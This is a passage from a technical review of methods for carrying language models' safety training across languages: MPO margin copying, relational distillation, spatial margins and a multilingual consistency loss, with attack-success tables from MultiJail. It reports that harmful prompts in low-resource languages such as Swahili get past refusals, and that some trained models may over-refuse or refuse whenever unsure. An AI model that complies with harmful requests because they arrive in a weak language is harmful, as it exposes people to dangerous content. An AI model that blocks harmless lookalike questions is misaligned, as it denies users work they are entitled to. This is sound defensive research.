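If the Swahili margin were 2.00, the multiplier would be positive and the step would reduce the margin. Zhao and colleagues' appendix describes the model as keeping or even enlarging a margin above the target, which contradicts the formula. Copying margins also transfers the teacher's weak preferences, so where the English model barely prefers the refusal, the loss will train the Swahili model to barely prefer it too.

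Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen. The loss is then zero when the student's margin is two-thirds of the teacher's, so MPO doesn't train these models to match the English margin.

### Results from 100 pairs per language

The training set came from 100 harmful English prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, the preferred answer was the model's own English refusal and the dispreferred answer came from the dataset. Translating these pairs into six other languages brought the total to 700, and every method in the comparison used the same pairs. The table gives the average ASR on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.

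| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 11.0% | 37.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 22.3% | 10.1% | 35.2% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 10.6% | 36.0% |
| IPO | 19.1% | 11.1% | 35.7% |
| SimPO | 23.0% | 11.3% | 36.5% |
| ORPO | 11.5% | 8.8% | 36.3% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 6.8% | 30.3% |

ORPO combines the output loss on the preferred answer with a comparison of the two answers' odds. MPO had the lowest average for every model. For Llama, the methods differed most in Swahili, where the ASR started at 37.8%. DPO lowered it only to 37.1%, IPO and SimPO raised it slightly, and MPO lowered it to 10.8%. In Arabic, where the model was already fairly safe, DPO did nearly as well as MPO.

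All the methods did poorly on Qwen. MPO only reduced the Swahili ASR from 98.1% to 92.4%, presumably because improving the margin doesn't make a model better at writing Swahili. The choice of strong language also mattered. The 30.3% in the table comes from copying Qwen's Chinese margins, and copying its English ones gave 35.6%. Qwen's margins in the two languages were almost equal, but the model was somewhat safer in Chinese.

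Llama's results are better than copying alone can explain. Its ASR in English was 14.6% before training, so a perfect copy of its English behaviour would have left Swahili near that level. Instead, Swahili ended at 10.8%, and English fell to 2.2%. Training seems to have made the model refuse more in general, which is unsurprising because every prompt was harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the gain could be over-refusal. Any over-refusal probably doesn't extend to everyday questions, since Llama's average score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation graded out of 10, went from 5.17 to 5.25, and its general knowledge score fell by less than a point.

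### Bad translations and more data

A mistranslated pair can be harmful in DPO because the loss keeps widening the margin between two answers that may no longer differ in the intended way. MPO stops widening the margin when it reaches the English value. Zhao and colleagues tested this by translating the training pairs with three versions of Meta's NLLB translation model, with 0.6, 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. The other methods' results varied considerably with translation quality, while MPO performed best with all three versions.

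They also tried two methods that use a language model to make pairs. In MAPO, the model writes several answers in the weak language, and a translation model ranks them by how closely they match the English answer. In LIDR, the model translates its own English pairs. Both normally train with DPO, and LIDR adds an output loss.

| Source of the pairs | Usual training, average ASR | MPO, average ASR |
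|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 16.4% | 4.7% |
| LIDR | 34.5% | 5.6% |

With LIDR's pairs, the usual training raised Llama's ASR in Swahili to 81.3%, more than twice the rate before training. MPO brought it to 11.1% with the same pairs. This is the clearest evidence that the target matters, not just the data.

Adding more pairs per language brought smaller and smaller gains for every method, and adding too many made some of the other methods worse. A developer with a limited budget will probably get more from checking a few hundred translations than from buying thousands.

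### Length and the frozen teacher

Refusals are usually short, and harmful answers are often long. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, and a harmful answer has 200 tokens with −0.5 each. The totals are −20 and −100, a margin of 80 in favour of the refusal, but the margin per token is −0.5, in favour of the harmful answer. Even with a total margin of 80, the model may still give harmful answers fairly often, because the total counts only one of a huge number of similar harmful answers.

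When Zhao and colleagues removed the division by length, training raised Llama's average ASR from 31.9% to 45.1%. In Swahili it reached 77.1%. They attribute this to the bias from long unsafe answers. More specifically, the loss may have pushed the student's margin in the wrong direction. If the Swahili translations in the example had twice as many tokens at the same log-probability per token, the totals would be −40 and −200 and the margin would be 160. The loss would then train the student to shrink its margin from 160 to 80, most easily by making the harmful answer more likely.

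Dividing by length doesn't remove every distortion from tokenisation. If a translation has twice as many tokens but the same total log-probability, its average per token is half as large, and so is the margin. A student that matches the English per-token margin must then separate the two answers by twice as much in total log-probability. This effect is too small to explain a drop from 1.58 to 0.05, but it means that equal per-token margins don't represent quite the same degree of preference.

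The teacher also has to stay frozen. When the team computed the English margin with the model in training, so that both margins could move, Llama's average ASR rose to 64.7%. Gemma's rose much less, to 8.0%, compared with 6.8% under MPO. The loss only measures the distance between the margins, so training can reduce it by lowering the English margin.

### Does the English margin matter, or just a large margin?

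Zhao and colleagues tested whether the English values carry useful information by replacing them with the same constant for every pair. The table shows the results for Llama, averaged over the test languages.

| Target margin | MultiJail ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 31.9% | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.9% | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.2% | 4.99 |
| 1.58 | 5.1% | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.1% | 4.47 |
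| 5.0 | 3.2% | 4.69 |
| 10.0 | 2.4% | 4.16 |
| 20.0 | 3.4% | 4.65 |
| English margin of each pair (MPO) | 6.0% | 5.25 |

The results for low constant targets show that changing the margin changes how the model behaves, which addresses the earlier concern that the two might only be correlated. A target of 0.1, below Llama's original Arabic margin of 0.60, made the model much easier to attack, raising the Arabic ASR from 16.8% to 63.4%. Raising the target to 1.0 lowered the ASR to 1.9%.

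Safety hardly improved further from 2.0 upwards, while general ability dropped. At 2.0, the MT-Bench score in Arabic fell from 5.43 to 3.43, even though the term that protects the English hidden states was still used. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to excessive changes to the weights.

The comparison in the middle of the table matters most for deciding what to copy. The constant 1.58 is the average English margin in the training set. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it brought only limited gains and that the margins of individual pairs are the better signal. Their figures don't support this for safety, since the constant had a slightly lower ASR than MPO. MPO's MT-Bench score was higher by only 0.08 points, and the constant scored higher in Bengali and Swahili. These differences are so small that the two are best treated as equal.

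In this experiment, MPO probably took only one useful number from English, the typical size of a good margin. That number is still useful because the neighbouring constants 1.0 and 2.0 were worse in one respect or the other, and a developer who measures the English average doesn't have to search for the right value.

The individual margins may matter more on other data. Every prompt in the training data and in MultiJail was harmful, so a strong preference for refusing was always right. A question that only sounds dangerous calls for a different margin, and a single constant can't provide both. In the toxicity experiment by Amini and colleagues, pairs differed in how much better one answer was, and treating them differently helped. Nobody has yet tested MPO with harmless questions added to both the training pairs and the evaluation.

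### When both answers become less likely

As the babbler in the three-token example showed, a margin fixes the difference between two log-probabilities but not their level. If the safe answer's log-probability falls from −10 to −30 and the harmful one's falls from −10 to −35, the margin grows from 0 to 5, although the model has become far less likely to write either answer. The lost probability must go to some third answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this point about IPO, whose target controls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but doesn't keep either one near its original value. The same applies to MPO's first term.

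In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. This is harmless if the probability moves to answers with the same meaning, but they found it can move to answers with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" in response to a single statement. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

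The cause is how a model turns its hidden state into logits. Each token's logit is the dot product of its own vector and the hidden state. Suppose the vectors have just one coordinate, which measures how negative a word is: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". With a hidden state of 1, the logits are 1, 1.5 and −1, and softmax gives 36% "No", 59% "Never" and 5% "Yes". "No" becomes more likely than "Never" only if the hidden state falls below 0. If training moves it to −1, the probabilities become 11% "No", 7% "Never" and 82% "Yes".

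The margin has gone from −0.5 to +0.5, as intended. A fixed target limits how far the margin goes but doesn't determine where the probability ends up. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement with IPO.

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, so some direction will usually make the right answer more likely. But the more the two answers have in common, the more of that direction cancels out. Fisch and colleagues found a related effect in a simplified model that ignores word order, where DPO moves probability towards text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer. If "I cannot help" is preferred to "I can help", that text would be "cannot cannot cannot". A safety test would count such answers as invalid rather than harmful.

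### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, had the model write two answers to each, and labeled refusal as better than compliance. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B. Both models showed similar drops on prompts they hadn't trained on.

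The models were already fairly safe, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and it shifted some probability to compliance. Pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect when the team trained on them separately.

To find such pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues propose the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H^+$ be the sum of the final-layer hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the dispreferred one:

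$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data, and it predicted displacement well on two general preference datasets, where counting the differences in the text did not. For the refusal data, the team used a version that corrects for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Training on the full dataset with an added output loss on the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less.

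MPO's training pairs are less exposed to this problem because each sets a refusal against a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues report margins, not the probabilities of the refusals, but Llama's low ASR is indirect evidence that those probabilities stayed high. They count invalid answers as failures, so an average ASR of 6% means the model properly refused 94% of the time.

The risk is greater for a developer who samples both answers from a model that already refuses most requests. It helps to keep only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, and to plot each answer's log-probability during training instead of just the margin. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls steadily, the student is probably moving towards some third answer, and reading a few of its replies will show which. Adding an output loss can prevent that fall, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem. ORPO and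 a method called CPO both include one. ORPO was the best of the methods compared with MPO on Llama, but CPO raised the average ASR from 31.9% to 44.2%.

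## Copying relations between examples

A preference margin fixes the gap between two answers but not the probability of either one. Relational distillation extends this idea to sets of examples. In a teacher's representation space, two requests for help with weapons might lie close together and a request for a bread recipe far from both. The student learns to match the distances and angles among the three requests, but it can put them anywhere in its own space.

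Park, Kim and colleagues developed the method for image models in *Relational Knowledge Distillation* (2019). They borrowed the idea from structural linguistics, in which a word gets its meaning only from how it differs from other words. They argued that, similarly, most of what a network knows lies in how it arranges examples relative to each other.

### Distances and angles

Let $t_i$ be the teacher's vector for example $i$ and $s_i$ the student's. Park and colleagues define one relation for pairs of examples and one for triples:

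$$\psi_D(t_i, t_j) = \frac{\lVert t_i - t_j \rVert}{\mu}, \qquad \psi_A(t_i, t_j, t_k) = \frac{(t_i - t_j)^\top (t_k - t_j)}{\lVert t_i - t_j \rVert \, \lVert t_k - t_j \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average distance between pairs in the current batch, which each model computes for its own vectors. The second formula is the cosine of the angle at the middle point, $t_j$. Each loss adds up the differences between the two models:

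$$L_D = \sum_{i,j} \ell\big(\psi_D(t_i,t_j),\, \psi_D(s_i,s_j)\big), \qquad L_A = \sum_{i,j,k} \ell\big(\psi_A(t_i,t_j,t_k),\, \psi_A(s_i,s_j,s_k)\big)$$

The function $\ell$ is the Huber loss. It equals half the squared difference for differences up to 1 and grows linearly after that, so a few badly placed examples can't dominate the total.

Suppose prompt A asks for help with a crime, B is a harmless question that sounds alarming, and C asks for a recipe. The teacher places A at (3, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (0, 4). The student places A at (3, 4), B at (0, 0) and C at (6, 0), so its crime request is as close to the recipe request as to the alarming question. The distances in the table are divided by each model's average distance, which is 4 for the teacher and 5.33 for the student.

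| Relation | Teacher | Student | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance A–B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.0176 |
| Distance B–C | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.0078 |
| Distance A–C | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.0488 |
| Cosine of the angle at A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.0512 |
| Cosine of the angle at B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.1800 |
| Cosine of the angle at C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0200 |

If each pair and each corner is counted once, the distance loss is 0.074 and the angle loss is 0.251. Most of the distance loss comes from A and C, which the student puts too close together. Both losses would be zero if the student's triangle had the same side ratios as the teacher's, 3:4:5.

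### What the losses ignore

Moving, rotating, reflecting or resizing that triangle doesn't change either relational loss. For example, if the student copied the teacher's three points exactly and then moved them all by 10 in both coordinates, both relational losses would be zero, while a loss that matches hidden states directly would be 200 for each prompt. The student's vectors can also have more coordinates than the teacher's. Stretching the space along one axis usually changes both relational losses.

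The angle loss also doesn't capture how points are spaced along a straight line. The angles between three such points are 0 or 180 degrees whatever the spacing, so moving the middle point towards either end changes the distance loss but not the angle loss.

This freedom is a problem when the weak language's vectors are in the wrong position. Suppose a harmful request scores 9 in English and a harmless counterpart scores 2, the same two requests score 5 and −2 in Swahili, and the model refuses anything above 6. Both pairs are 7 apart, so a loss that compares distances within English with distances within Swahili is already zero, but the model still answers the harmful Swahili request. The same happens if the Swahili vectors separate harmful from harmless requests along a different direction from the English ones, because rotating the vectors doesn't change these losses. Reflecting the vectors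 doesn't change them either, so even swapping the harmful and harmless requests would not increase the loss.

Pairs that mix the two languages would fix this. The harmful Swahili request, at 5, is only 3 away from the harmless English one, at 2, but the teacher's distance between them is 7. A developer who suspects a shifted threshold or a rotated direction should therefore include both languages in every batch.

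Park and colleagues similarly advise against using their losses alone where individual output values matter, as in the last layer of a classifier, and recommend adding an ordinary loss there. Individual values also matter for refusal, because the decision depends on where a request falls and not just on which requests are near it.

### Students that beat their teachers

Relational distillation did best in metric learning, where the goal is the arrangement of examples itself. Images of the same kind of car or bird should end up close together. The score, recall@1, is the share of images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same category. Park and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the teacher and a smaller ResNet-18 as the student.

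| Model and training | Cars 196 | CUB-200-2011 (birds) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 77.17 | 61.24 |
| Small student, no teacher | 68.79 | 53.92 |
| Small student, hidden states matched directly | 73.10 | 54.52 |
| Small student, similarity ranks | 77.00 | 57.17 |
| Small student, distances and angles | 82.50 | 60.67 |
| Student the size of the teacher, distances and angles | 85.65 | 65.68 |

On cars, the small student beat its teacher by more than five points without using any category labels. Park and colleagues suggest that distances carry finer information than the labels that trained the teacher, which only mark two images as the same kind or different kinds. But about half of the lead came from allowing the student's vectors to have any length, while the teacher's had to have length one. With the same restriction, the small student scored 80.00. Repeating the process with the improved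 student as the teacher brought no further gain.

When Park and colleagues tested the car-trained student on birds, dogs and general objects, its recall was much lower than on cars, while the teacher did about as well as the network had before any training on cars. They conclude that the method adapts a model strongly to its training domain but weakens its generalisation to others. This is a serious drawback for alignment, because a developer usually wants training in four languages to help in the fifth.

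The gains were smaller in ordinary classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a student trained only on labels reached 71.26% accuracy. Adding distances and angles raised this to 72.97%, but ordinary distillation of the teacher's probabilities reached 74.26%. Using both gave 74.66%, so relations added 0.4 points to distillation alone. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, they added 0.5 points.

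### Matching correlations when the teacher is much stronger

In *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, Huang, You and colleagues (2022) applied the relational idea to probabilities. They noticed that better teachers often didn't produce better students. A strong teacher's probabilities can differ so much from what a small student can produce that trying to match them with KL divergence disturbs training. They argued that the teacher's ranking of the classes is mainly what matters in use.

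Their method, DIST, replaces KL divergence with one minus the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of probabilities:

$$d(p_S, p_T) = 1 - \rho(p_S, p_T)$$

The distance DIST uses is zero whenever the student's list of scores is the teacher's multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. DIST applies it across classes for each image and across images for each class. In the comparison across images, for example, a photo of a cat should score higher on "cat" than a photo of a dog, which should score higher than a photo of a plane.

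When the teacher's ImageNet accuracy increased from 73.31% to 78.31%, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student trained with ordinary distillation fell slightly, from 71.21% to 71.12%. With DIST, the student's accuracy rose from 72.07% to 72.24%. DIST's advantage is only about one point, but it grew as the teacher got stronger.

Huang and colleagues also tested Park's losses with strong teachers and modern training methods. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

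| Teacher and student | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | Park's losses | DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-34 | 76.8% | 77.2% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 73.6% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.0% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Swin-L, ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| Swin-L, Swin-T | 81.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 82.3% |

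On CIFAR-100, Park's losses did worse than ordinary distillation for all six pairs of networks that Huang and colleagues tried, and worse than having no teacher for five of them. They suspect that a teacher's intermediate features are harder for a student to recover than the teacher's predictions.

A correlation loss can be a problem for safety because it doesn't require the student to match the teacher's actual probabilities. In the earlier example with four first tokens, the teacher gave "I" 70%, "Sorry" 20%, "Sure" 3% and "The" 7%. A student that halves each of these numbers and adds 12.5 points gives them 47.5%, 22.5%, 14% and 16%. The correlation is perfect and the loss is zero, yet "Sure" is almost five times as likely as it was under the teacher. With a real vocabulary, the same flattening would spread half of the probability over mostly nonsensical openings. Huang and colleagues normally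 add a loss on the correct label, which counteracts this. In a safety setting, an output loss on a known good refusal would have the same effect.

### Resembling the teacher and generalising well

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) draws a distinction that underlies these results, between *fidelity*, how closely a student's predictions match the teacher's, and *generalisation*, how well the student does on new examples. The two can conflict. When a ResNet-56 learned from another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, adding synthetic training images made the student agree with its teacher more often but lowered its accuracy. Without those images, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which is only possible if it doesn't copy the teacher exactly. When the teacher was an average of three networks, and so considerably better than the student, fidelity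 and accuracy rose together.

High fidelity was also surprisingly hard to achieve. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The obstacle was optimisation, as Stanton and colleagues showed by mixing the teacher's final weights into the student's random starting weights. A share of 25% or less made little difference, but 37.5% produced nearly perfect agreement.

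For relational distillation, they compared the networks' internal representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between examples in one network match those in another, with a maximum score of 1. Student and teacher scored between 0.89 and 0.94 at three depths of the network, but chose the same label for only 77% of test images. Giving the student the teacher's initial weights raised CKA slightly but did not change how often they agreed. Two networks can therefore represent the similarities between examples in much the same way and still label many of those examples differently.

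More recent work on language models supports the distinction. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. On all six mathematics tests, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to perform worse, though the correlation was statistically significant on only two. These correlations compare different students, so they don't show what would happen if one student moved closer to its teacher. The largest teacher was not always the best, since Qwen2.5-1.5B learned more from the 7B model than from the 14B one. But a teacher that had not been trained for the task could cut a student's performance by up to 40%.

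Their three methods were copying text, matching distributions with reverse KL, and matching distributions partly on the student's own text; none copied relations. The choice among them made no significant difference to average results in mathematics and commonsense reasoning. In instruction following, only the two distribution-matching methods beat ordinary fine-tuning. Alignment resembles instruction following more than multiple-choice questions, so the choice of target probably matters for alignment too.

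Cao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, address Huang's concern that a teacher's exact values may not suit the student. Their student copies the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's token distribution, a relation between two versions of one model. This improved ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with reference texts. *ALRA* (2026) applies relational matching to language-model pre-training and distinguishes relations among examples from relations among output classes, a distinction similar to the one between Park's and Huang's methods.

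### How far the image results carry over

The geometry carries over completely from image classifiers to language models, since a loss that ignores shifts and rotations does so for Swahili prompts as well as for photographs of cars. The size of the gains in image classification is a much poorer guide to the gains in language models, because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a language model has to write a whole answer. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare failures, and a safety developer may care most about the last 3% of harmful requests.

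The students' starting weights also differ. Most of the image students began with weights unrelated to the teacher's, while in self-distillation across languages the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. Stanton's optimisation problem should therefore be milder, but it remains because the teacher is given English text and the student Swahili, so having the teacher's weights no longer guarantees that the student matches the teacher.

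Fidelity is also a less obvious goal in alignment than in compression. If the teacher refuses 97% of harmful requests, a perfect copy complies with the other 3%. Qin and colleagues' Llama-3-8B student improved on its teacher by departing from it, and ended with a lower attack success rate. But departing from the teacher may make the student's confidence less well calibrated. In Stanton's experiments with groups of networks as teachers, the most faithful student always had the best-calibrated confidence, even when another student was more accurate.

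*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes relational losses as often more robust when teacher and student differ a lot, provided that the relations reflect transferable information and not quirks of the teacher. There is some evidence that they do for safety across languages. Aziz and colleagues compared harmfulness coordinates from high-resource languages with random directions, calibrating both on the same examples from the target language. The harmfulness coordinates did better for all three models at every number of examples tested. Geometry from high-resource languages evidently contains information useful in weak languages, although this experiment adjusted a classifier and did not train a model to copy the geometry.

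### From preference margins to spatial margins

A preference margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers to the same prompt. Like Park's distances, it doesn't change if both values shift by the same amount. But unlike them it has a sign, which shows whether the student gives a higher probability to the harmful answer or to the refusal.

A *spatial margin* is a relation between a harmful prompt and a group of harmless ones. It describes the model's hidden states before the model has written anything. A simple version is the distance from the harmful prompt's vector to the average harmless vector $\mu_N$ in the same language, and the gap $g$ is how much of that distance the weak language lacks:

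$$d(x) = \lVert h(x) - \mu_N \rVert, \qquad g(x) = d_{\text{English}}(x) - d_{\text{Swahili}}(x)$$

Researchers had already used separation of this kind as a measurement. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) compared seven models before and after alignment and found large differences between languages in how far alignment had separated toxic from harmless text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, turns the measurement into a training signal. It reports that harmful prompts in low-resource languages lie closer to the harmless ones than they do in English, and that the gap correlates strongly with attack success rates. (This is compatible with Aziz and colleagues' high AUROC scores, since two groups can move closer together without overlapping.)

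The paper's method, SMO (spatial margin gap-based optimisation), separately uses each example's gap between English and the target language. Suppose one harmful request is 8 units from the harmless prompts in English and 2 in Swahili, while another is 4 units away in English and 3 in Swahili. The gaps are 6 and 1, so the first request needs far more correction. A fixed target of 6 for both would push the second well past its English value of 4.

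SMO brought attack success rates in low-resource languages close to zero, and often to zero, for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models kept strong general multilingual performance, and SMO is designed to preserve English performance. These results look better than those of MPO, which barely helped Qwen in Swahili, but the two methods are comparable only under the same rule for invalid answers. MPO's figures include incoherent answers, and it's not obvious how moving harmful prompts away from harmless ones would teach a model to write Swahili.

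The two kinds of margin may also be connected inside the model. Zhao and colleagues plotted Llama's hidden states for English, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili prompts before and after MPO and found that their arrangement had changed, although MPO's loss on the weak languages compares only answer probabilities. The plots can't show whether this change caused the safer behaviour. Measuring the spatial margin after MPO and the preference margin after SMO would show how far each method achieves the other's goal.

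A clear advantage of a spatial margin over MPO's signal is that its definition includes harmless prompts. MPO trained only on harmful prompts, so a model could have satisfied its signal fairly well by refusing everything. How well the harmless prompts protect against over-refusal depends on which ones the developer picks. If they are all everyday instructions, training could widen the margin just by separating alarming words from ordinary ones, so the set should include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

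The English margins of individual prompts may also matter less than their average. In MPO, giving every pair the average margin as its target worked about as well as copying each pair's own margin. A similar test of SMO would replace each prompt's English distance with the mean and measure the effect on refusals of both harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes.

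## Copying representations

Copying representations is stricter than copying relations, because each Swahili prompt must produce much the same vector as its English translation. The approach assumes that a model's later layers work only from what the earlier layers pass on. If a question about bombs produces the same internal state in every language, the later layers can't treat the languages differently, and a refusal learned in English should apply in all of them. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that inputs with the same meaning in different languages already have similar representations in the intermediate layers, which is a reason to expect at least partial success.

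A complete match would go too far, because the model also has to answer in the right language. If the last prompt token had the same final-layer vector in both languages, every possible first token of the answer would have the same probability in both. The model could not reliably begin with "Sorry" in English and "Samahani" in Swahili. So a developer has to choose which part of the vector to match, and at which layer.

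### The Multi-Lingual Consistency loss

Bu and colleagues add one term, the Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) loss, to ordinary safety training in English. They compute it for each prompt as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt in $m$ languages. For each language, the method takes the hidden state of the last prompt token, by default from the final layer.
2. A small linear layer, which learns along with the model, projects each hidden state to a shorter vector. The method then scales each vector to length one.
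3. The $m$ vectors become the columns of a matrix, which has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$. The first measures how much of the vectors lies along their main common direction, and the others measure what is left along directions perpendicular to it.
4. The loss rewards the first singular value for dominating the rest:

$$L_{\text{MLC}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

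The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between the singular values. The full training loss is the English alignment loss, such as DPO, plus $\lambda$ times $L_{\text{MLC}}$.

Because every column has length one, the squares of the singular values add up to $m$, so the first can grow only if the others shrink. For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+|c|}$ and $\sqrt{1-|c|}$. The table uses $\tau = 0.2$, which Bu and colleagues found to be the best compromise.

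| Case | English | Swahili | $c$ | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Diverging | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Perpendicular | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Opposite | (1, 0) | (−0.96, −0.28) | −0.96 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

In the diverging case, for instance, the gap between the singular values is 0.28. Dividing it by 0.2 gives 1.41, so the loss is ln(1 + e^−1.41) = 0.22.

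The last row shows that the formula only requires the vectors to lie on one line, so vectors that point in opposite directions also satisfy it. This gap doesn't seem to matter in practice, since Bu and colleagues found high similarity between all ten languages after training.

With two languages, the main direction lies halfway between them, so the loss pulls the English vector towards Swahili as much as it pulls the Swahili vector towards English. In MPO, by contrast, English is a fixed target. Here, only the English alignment loss keeps the shared behaviour safe. The formula also doesn't keep different prompts apart, so a projection that sent every prompt, harmful or harmless, in the same direction would have a loss close to zero.

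### What the loss adds to English-only training

Bu and colleagues trained on 2,835 English preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-4o to translate only the prompts into nine other languages, so the training set had no answers in those languages. The table gives the safety rate, which is the share of answers to 180 held-out prompts that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, before | DPO | DPO + MLC | Gemma-2-9B, before | DPO | DPO + MLC |
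|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% | 41.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 95.0% |
| Average of all ten | 59.6% | 66.4% | 95.9% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 96.5% |

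English-only DPO barely changed Qwen's Swahili, while adding the MLC loss brought every language above 90%. (The paper prints two variances for Qwen's final result, 0.07 and 0.70, so the individual rates are a better guide to how even it is. For Gemma it prints an average of 96.83%, but the ten rates average 96.5%.)

Some of the Swahili improvement probably comes from replacing incoherent answers with coherent ones. The judge is told to score answers higher if they follow the user's instructions, so it may count incoherent text as unsafe. On MultiJail, where the judge had a separate label for invalid answers, untrained Qwen's ASR in Swahili was only 30.8%. DPO lowered that to 25.1%, and DPO with MLC lowered it to 0.6%, so harmful answers did become much rarer. But Bu and colleagues report that the trained model often responds in English to prompts in low-resource languages, though they give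 no rate. An English refusal is safe but of little use to someone who reads only Swahili.

The effect extended to languages outside the training set. Across Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, Qwen's average ASR on MultiJail was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after DPO and 0.5% after DPO with MLC. But Qwen was already fairly safe in all five, so the test doesn't show what would happen in an unseen language as weak as Pashto.

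The MLC loss also worked for smaller models, with average safety rates of 94.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.5% for the 3B version. English-only DPO spread less to other languages as the models grew, adding 16 points to the average safety rate at 1.5B, 10 at 3B and 7 at 7B. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models must share more of their internal space between languages, while larger ones can keep separate regions. If this trend continues beyond 7B, larger models will need an explicit consistency loss more than small ones do.

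MLC improved safety with all four alignment methods tested, but the gains were larger with DPO and SimPO than with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. MLC transfers the behaviour that English training produces to other languages, so a weak result in English limits the results in those languages.

### Understanding, or refusing when unsure?

Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of the translated training sentences by cutting them short, adding stray characters or inserting unrelated text. The average safety rate was 96.6%, compared with 95.9% for the clean translations. They conclude that safety is a high-level property that survives moderate noise.

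The model may instead have learned something cruder than the meaning of each prompt. A model that refuses whenever it struggles to understand a prompt in a low-resource language would also do well on this test, whatever the quality of the translations. Bu and colleagues describe something similar in their examples, where uncertainty about the language leads the model to block harmful queries. They don't report how often it also blocks harmless ones.

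The results on general knowledge tests are somewhat reassuring. Qwen's score on MMLU, which is in English, barely changed with training, from 76.4 to 76.3. On MMMLU-lite, a smaller version of the multilingual MMMLU test, Qwen fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while Gemma rose from 49.3 to 54.6. With the damaged translations, however, Qwen's MMMLU-lite score dropped to 45.8, so poor translations harm the model even if the safety rate doesn't show it.

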